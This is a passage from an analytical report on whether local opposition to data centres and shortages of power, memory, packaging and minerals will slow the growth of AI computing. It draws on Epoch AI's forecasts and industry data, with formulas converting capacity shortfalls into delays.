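Developers can also build elsewhere. They often announce several projects at once and see which gets permits and power first, as Latitude Media (2026) reports. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some withdraw before a vote to avoid a public rejection that other counties could cite, then reapply with a new design or look for a friendlier place. Developers may well still build as much as they intended, though probably later.

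Opposition is often one of several reasons for a delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, to get its first power in 2029 instead of 2027. Its developers applied for permits for two gas power plants, each with requested emissions just below the level that triggers stricter federal review. State officials doubted that the plants could stay below that level. They postponed their decision, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to change its proposal.

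Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators began a full review when the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. Organised opponents slowed each step, but the campus would have needed the permits and the pipeline even if no one had opposed it. It isn't clear how much of the two years was due to opposition.

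A rough formula combines these adjustments:

$$\text{capacity lost per year} = \frac{V}{c} \times \frac{b(1-m)}{T}$$

Here $V$ is the announced value, $c$ is the cost per gigawatt, $b$ is the share of the capacity that developers would otherwise have built, $m$ is the share of that capacity that moves elsewhere, and $T$ is the number of years over which it would have opened. The table applies the formula to Heatmap Pro's $260 billion, with invented values for $b$, $m$ and $T$.

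| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gigawatt | $33.3 billion | $13 billion |
| Share that developers would have built | 50% | 80% |
| Share that moves elsewhere | 50% | 20% |
| Years over which it would have opened | 5 | 3 |
| Capacity lost per year | 0.4 GW | 4.3 GW |

Ontiveros and colleagues expected the United States to add 21 GW of data centres in 2026. The loss from nine months of cancellations would equal about 2% of that in the first case and 20% in the second. Better evidence on how often rejected projects move elsewhere would narrow this range considerably, but the trackers' totals don't show where the developers went next.

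### What developers built in 2026

In February, *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reported the first fall in construction since 2020. By mid-year, the property firm CBRE was reporting record construction, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026). Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also found that delays and moratoria had not stopped growth in new construction.

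CBRE put capacity in the main American markets at 10.9 GW, with only 1.4% of it vacant. That leaves about 150 MW for new tenants, less than the capacity of an average cancelled project. The low vacancy rate shows that customers want more space than developers can provide, but a shortage of power or equipment would have the same effect as local opposition. Atlanta also overtook northern Virginia in construction. Building may be moving away from Virginia, but the long wait for power there could explain this as easily as opposition.

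The number of planned American projects in a database from the research firm Cleanview rose by 203% between March and August 2026, according to Construction Dive (2026), but this figure may exaggerate the real growth. The number of operating data centres in the database rose by 124% in the same five months. Large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so much of that increase probably came from Cleanview finding sites that already existed. Some of the rise in planned projects may likewise have come from finding plans that already existed.

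The largest American technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Heatmap Pro's figure of $260 billion in cancelled investment covers spending planned over many years, so although it equals nearly a third of that total, the two are not directly comparable. Spread over five years, the cancelled investment comes to $52 billion a year, or 6.5% of the companies' expected 2026 spending.

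### Sightline's estimate of late projects

In February 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open that year. The firm tracks 777 projects larger than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. About 140 of these, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had made no visible progress. Sightline also reported that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late.

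Sightline named power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as the causes, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Many people have nonetheless cited the estimate as evidence of what opposition can do. A quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed a source of power, so many would probably have been late even without opposition. Sightline had recorded only nine outright cancellations.

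Even if Sightline is right, 2026 will be a record year. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW is late, between 8 and about 11 GW will still open on time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, itself a record. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to exceed that total.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction with satellite images and local filings, checked the American part of the estimate in June. They found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the largest companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for rented sites. The analysts argue that Sightline's list contains too many speculative projects that nobody should have expected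 in 2026.

SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has an interest in criticising Sightline's. Its point about construction is still persuasive, because satellite images can show a half-finished building that a list of announcements misses. But a forecast can stay nearly the same and still be wrong. The check also came before New York's statewide moratorium, the pause in Texas and most of the cancellations that Heatmap Pro counted in the third quarter.

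*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that in July the energy intelligence firm Currence, like Sightline, expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late. Currence gave the same figures that Sightline had in February for projects (777), announced capacity (190 GW) and capacity under construction (5 GW), so its report repeats the earlier estimate and is not an independent check.

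### Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore

Three places outside the United States restricted data centres several years earlier, so more of the consequences are visible. Officials in all three acted largely because of pressure on electricity supplies or land, which makes these cases better evidence about the effects of restrictions than about the effects of protests.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they used about 7% of its electricity. It lifted the pause in 2022 and made companies compete for a limited amount of new capacity under strict efficiency rules. In 2023 it chose four proposals, which shared about 80 megawatts, and the following year it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more. Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, had almost no large data centres in 2021, but developers then built several hundred megawatts there. Cheaper land and power attracted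 some of that growth, so not all of it would otherwise have gone to Singapore.

Data centre companies that already had contracts kept expanding in Dublin despite the grid operator's freeze on most new connections. Data centres' electricity use in Ireland rose from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to nearly 7 in 2024, and their share of the country's metered consumption rose from 14% to 22%. In December 2025, the energy regulator set terms requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand, and eventually to get most of their electricity from Irish renewable sources.

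Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in 2019. They allowed building again a year later, with limits on location and power use. Amsterdam has since tightened its rules, and in 2025 it ruled out new data centres until at least 2030. The national government has also restricted the largest data centres to two areas in the north of the country.

Opposition had a more direct effect in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, where Meta planned a data centre on 166 hectares of farmland. A local party that opposed the project won the town's election in March 2022, the Dutch Senate objected to the sale of state-owned land for it, and Meta dropped the plan that summer.

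Building therefore continued under old contracts in Dublin, moved partly from Singapore to a neighbouring country, and resumed for a time in Amsterdam. Singapore's pause still delayed building there, since four years passed before it chose any new projects. These developers could also relocate more easily than American ones can, because only a few places had restrictions. American developers face opposition groups in 49 states, and a project that leaves one county may meet a moratorium in the next.

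### Has opposition caused a national slowdown?

If opposition were slowing the growth of computing capacity nationwide, construction starts would fall across the country even though companies could still get chips and power. Starts would fall most in places with restrictions, and extra building elsewhere would not make up for the loss. Companies might also have accelerators and power contracts but nowhere to use them. Researchers could test for such a slowdown by comparing counties that adopted moratoria with similar counties that did not, and by tracking where rejected projects went.

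The data from 2026 do not show that opposition has reduced computing capacity. Construction reached a record after an early dip, chips are still scarce, and forecasts of demand have risen. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 by 83% in six months, to 194 GW. The increase shows that analysts expect companies to want more computing, but it doesn't show that local governments will let them build it.

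New proposals show the clearest sign of a possible slowdown. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the power proposed worldwide for very large data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. If developers worldwide proposed capacity at the same rate as in 2025, the capacity proposed in North America fell by a fifth. Developers may have moved some projects abroad to avoid opposition, but they also had other reasons to announce large campuses there, including the long wait for power in the United States.

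Construction data would not yet show most of the capacity lost to this year's cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre, and opponents usually stop projects early in that process. Most data centres that opened in 2026 got their land and permits before opposition became widespread. Dublin's data centres likewise kept growing for years after the freeze.

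The risk may also be increasing. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned American capacity faced new risk, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Much of that capacity is probably speculative, and a project at risk can still go ahead. If opposition is causing a national slowdown, it should start to appear in construction starts in 2027 and in new capacity opening from about 2028.

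## Physical limits in forecasts of AI computing

In 2024, Epoch AI published one of the most detailed forecasts of AI computing. It estimated how large a training run (the calculation that produces an AI model) companies could carry out by 2030, given four limits: power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency, which is the unavoidable delay when chips pass results to one another. It concluded that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the size of the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. The forecast did not include local opposition, so it will have missed the effect if opposition starts to reduce new capacity in 2028.

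### How the 2024 forecast worked

The largest AI training runs of 2024 used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and their size had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring them to about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations. The question was whether anything would interrupt the trend.

For power, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

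$$27 \text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6 \text{ GW}$$

Utilities' plans suggested that American data-centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI estimated that the largest company could devote about 26% of that 30 GW, or 8 GW, to one training run spread over several sites.

For chips, it assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with the expansion of packaging and HBM, and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

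The data estimate uses a rule of thumb about the best balance between a model's size and its training data. A run takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words or images) it trains on. The rule sets $D$ at $20N$, so

$$\text{operations} = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2$$

Twice as much data therefore allows a run four times as large.

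Latency matters because a model trains on one batch of data after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer in turn. A larger model has more layers and needs more batches, so at some size a run can't finish in a reasonable time however many chips it uses.

| Limit | What could be available by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
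| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | Runs of up to about nine months | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

The tightest limit sets the result, as in the formula for the scarcest input. Epoch AI expected that to be power, followed by chips.

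The forecast has no separate estimate for minerals or for local opposition to data centres. It mentions politics only as a possible obstacle to power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines. It accounts indirectly for ordinary shortages and permit delays, because these had already slowed the growth rates it extrapolates from. Those rates would not reflect a sudden loss of gallium or a wave of moratoria on data centres.

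### How its assumptions compare with events

Most of the forecast's assumptions about supply have turned out too low so far.

| | 2024 forecast | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Growth of 30–100% a year | Packaging capacity grew about 120% a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| New American data centres | About 7 GW in 2026, at 15% yearly growth | SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW in 2026 |
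| Power for AI | 30 GW in the United States by 2030 | Chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW |
| Largest single site | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1.1 GW already |

TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI later collected. The power estimates cover different areas, but the United States has a large share of the world's AI chips and will probably pass 30 GW well before 2030. Epoch AI deliberately limited its power estimate to what utilities were planning, and developers have since built much more of their own generation than those plans allowed for.

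The supply of chips also looks sufficient. The forecast implied that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would need about 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 100 million around the end of 2027.

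Training runs have kept up with the trend too. The largest in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Fourfold yearly growth from that level would reach the forecast size in late 2029. The forecast may still prove wrong about which limit is tightest, since parts for chips have been at least as scarce as power.

### What limited chip output in 2025

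Epoch AI's estimate that four designers used over 90% of advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies, covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It worked backwards from their chip sales:

$$\text{share of supply} = \frac{n \times a / y}{S}$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips made, $a$ is the amount of the component in each chip, $y$ is the fraction of components that survive manufacturing, and $S$ is world supply.

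None of these numbers is public for every company. Epoch AI estimated chip numbers by dividing revenue by likely prices, and adjusted Nvidia's and AMD's figures for chips and parts in stock. TSMC makes about 90% of the dies, so Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices and scaled up the result. It based packaging supply on analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity. For HBM, it compared dollar values, using an estimate by the memory maker Micron that the market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

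Epoch AI also allowed for the time it takes to make a chip. TSMC finishes a die about 16 weeks before the complete chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. Chips that shipped in 2025 therefore used packaging capacity from roughly November 2024 to October 2025. Capacity was growing so fast that using the calendar year would have understated the packaging share by about 7%.

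Each estimate could be well off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its sales figures an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the component study leaves out Google's and Amazon's stocks, so it probably undercounts their use. But no plausible error would account for the difference between 90% and 12%.

A high share doesn't prove that a component was scarce. Chipmakers produce HBM almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would use nearly all of it even in a glut. Reports about suppliers and buyers are better evidence of scarcity. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Packaging was less scarce by then, and the four designers' share of it had fallen to 80–85%.

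American export controls had also given the four designers a one-time supply of extra memory. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before the United States restricted those sales. American companies then took up that supply.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage has since spread to ordinary memory because manufacturers can switch some production from one kind to the other. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the capacity for making DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and NAND, the flash memory that stores files (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

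Makers of phones and computers have had to raise prices and sell less. Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). PC shipments fell by over 20%, as Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* reports. IDC expects these declines to continue:

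| | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone shipments | 1.27 billion | down 14% | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $450 | up 28.7% | $682 |
| PC shipments | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from IDC's percentages. The biggest decline is in cheap phones, with the number priced under $200 forecast to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, and Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC doesn't expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools.

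This is diversion on a much larger scale than in the helium shortage. AI companies can keep growing for a limited time while phone buyers go without memory. If AI companies already have half of the memory capacity, taking the rest would only double their supply. That would cover less than nine months of growth at 2.6-fold a year, if their memory use grew as fast as their computing.

### How fast AI computing is growing

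| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | From 2022 to the end of 2025 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips | 2.6-fold | Latest year, reported in November 2026 |
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| Computing used for leading language models | about 5-fold | Since 2020 |

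Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the 2.6-fold figure, down from the 3.3-fold figure Epoch AI published in January 2026. Much of the drop probably comes from the end of a sales surge rather than the start of a physical limit. Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

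Companies achieved these growth rates despite shortages of chip packaging, memory and power. Growth would have been faster without the shortages, though nobody has measured by how much.

Leading AI companies' use of computing has been growing faster than the world's total AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's use grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because the company took a larger share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their combined use grew fourfold a year and the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in a little over three years, after which their use could grow no faster than the total.

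### Turning a shortage into a delay

When capacity grows this quickly, a large loss can amount to a short delay. Suppose planned capacity grows by a factor $g$ each year. If a shortage leaves actual capacity below the plan, the delay in years is

$$d = \frac{\ln(\text{planned capacity} / \text{actual capacity})}{\ln g}$$

If computing capacity grows by a factor of $g$ = 2.6 a year and everything arrives six months late, capacity at any given time is lower by a factor of $2.6^{0.5}$, or about 1.6. That is a large gap, but the delay stays at six months.

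Now suppose a tenth of one year's additions are never built, but everything else arrives on time. Capacity starts the year at 1 and is planned to grow by 1.6, to 2.6. It instead reaches 2.44, about 6% less than planned. The formula gives a delay of 0.07 years, or 24 days. A year later, if the next additions go to plan, the missing 0.16 is only 2.4% of the planned total.

| Shortage, with planned growth of 2.6-fold a year | Capacity compared with plan | Delay |
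|---|---|---|
| A tenth of one year's additions lost | 6% lower | 24 days |
| A tenth of additions lost every year | Up to 10% lower | Up to 1.3 months |
| A fifth of additions lost every year | Up to 20% lower | Up to 2.8 months |
| Everything six months late | 38% lower | 6 months |
| Growth falls to 2-fold a year for four years | 65% lower | 13 months |

In the previous section's high estimate, cancelled projects reduce the United States' 2026 additions by about a fifth. Even if the same share were lost worldwide every year, AI computing would be less than three months behind where it would otherwise have been. A shortage that lowers the growth rate has a much larger effect, because the gap widens every year. Opposition would lower the growth rate only if it kept blocking a larger share of new projects each year.

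This delay applies to the world's total capacity. A company whose data centre opens two years late loses two years at that site, and its competitors may gain.

### How efficiency softens a limit

Better chips and software let companies do more with the hardware they can obtain. If new chips are 44% faster each year, as the 2024 forecast assumed, 2.6-fold annual growth in computing requires about 1.8 times as many chips each year (2.6/1.44). If a shortage cut the growth in chip numbers from 80% to 40% a year, computing would still double each year, as in the last row of the table above.

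Efficiency has also eased the power limit. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled about every ten. Computing per watt at these sites has therefore risen by roughly 43% a year, well above the 28% that the 2024 forecast assumed. Because both doubling times are rounded, the actual rate could be anywhere from 26% to 63%.

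The gains are larger for some uses. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, so each unit of rated computing could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as before. Software can also let a smaller model do what once required a larger one. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

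Efficiency helps least when a better chip needs more of the scarce input. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as the H200, so a memory shortage limits the newer chip more. Epoch AI estimates that HBM grew from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

Demand for AI computing can also grow faster than efficiency improves. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) modelled services that generate video from text. In their main scenario, the number of videos grows 12.8-fold between 2026 and 2030. The number of chips needed grows 44-fold, despite better chips and software, because the videos also become longer and sharper. The model leaves out limits on supply, so it cannot show whether companies could get that many chips.

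### Why a small share today can become a limit

An input that AI barely uses can still run short after several more doublings. Suppose AI uses a share $s$ of an input, its use grows by a factor $g$ each year, and total supply grows by a factor $h$. AI would need all of the supply after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g/h)}$$

years. The table assumes that AI's use of each input grows 1.8-fold a year, in line with the number of chips.

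| Input | Current share | Assumed growth in supply | Years until AI would need all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | about 50% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Advanced processor dies | 12% | 20% | 5.2 |
| Copper | 4% | 2% | 5.7 |

The supply growth rate for dies is the top of the range in the 2024 forecast, and the other two growth rates are round numbers. The copper share covers all data centres and the power plants and grids that supply them. If AI accounts for half of that share, copper lasts about a year longer.

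AI will never use all the world's copper, because prices would rise and growth would slow long before then. The table shows that using only a small share of a resource does little to delay a shortage. Data centres' share of copper is a third of AI's share of dies, but the two would run out within about six months of each other because copper supply grows more slowly.

S&P Global's forecast for data centres' copper use implies growth of less than 6% a year until 2040. Anyone who expects AI hardware to keep growing by 80% a year can't use that forecast as evidence that copper will be plentiful. For data centres' demand for copper to grow that slowly, the expansion of AI hardware would have to slow sharply, or each unit of hardware would have to use far less copper.

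### Why forecasters disagree

People who expect growth to continue through 2030 mostly argue that AI companies can pay suppliers to expand. The 2024 forecast estimated that building and running gas plants for a training run would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips, or 40% by 2030. It cited the American gas-plant boom of the early 2000s as a precedent. In 2025, Epoch AI used the same reasoning to argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that reports of delayed data centres rely too heavily on speculative projects.

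Those who expect a slowdown put more weight on how long suppliers take to respond. CSIS and Ontiveros et al. point to the American grid, where new power plants and lines take years to build. Memory customers have already offered to finance factories, but IDC still doesn't expect the shortage to ease before late 2028. It expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, so its forecast is worse for phones than for AI. The IEA takes a middle position, with bottlenecks slowing the fastest growth before 2030 and faster growth possible afterwards.

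Forecasts disagree partly because they predict different things. Training runs can keep getting larger after growth in total capacity slows, if developers use a larger share of their chips or let the runs last longer. Shortages can also get worse while capacity grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens AI services could produce was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. At those rates, even a threefold surplus would disappear in about a year. Epoch AI expects this to raise prices for the best models and increase the use of small ones, but it calls its demand figures highly uncertain.

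Forecasts of power use in 2030 can also imply an unstated slowdown. The following estimates start from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and assume that computing per watt keeps rising by 43% a year.

| AI power worldwide in 2030 | Growth in power per year | Implied growth in computing per year | Delay by the end of 2030, compared with 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW (cited by Works in Progress) | 27% | 1.8-fold | 1.9 years |
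| 327 GW (RAND's upper figure) | 61% | 2.3-fold | 8 months |
| 960 GW (doubling every year) | 100% | 2.9-fold | None |

The gap between forecasts of 100 and 327 GW matters more than any single mineral or cancelled project examined so far. A low forecast could reflect weak demand or physical limits, so it doesn't by itself support the view that AI will run short of power.

The record since 2024 supports the optimists' forecasts for the next year or two. Companies more than doubled AI computing each year despite several shortages, and forecasts based on utilities' plans were much too low. The record is weaker evidence about 2029 or 2030, because some of that growth came from sources that are running out, such as memory that once went into phones.

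A lack of money could also slow growth before physical limits do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow or raise money from investors, but the optimists' case depends on them continuing to outbid everyone else. If lenders became cautious, the companies would order fewer chips and turbines, so the shortages would ease while AI computing grew more slowly.
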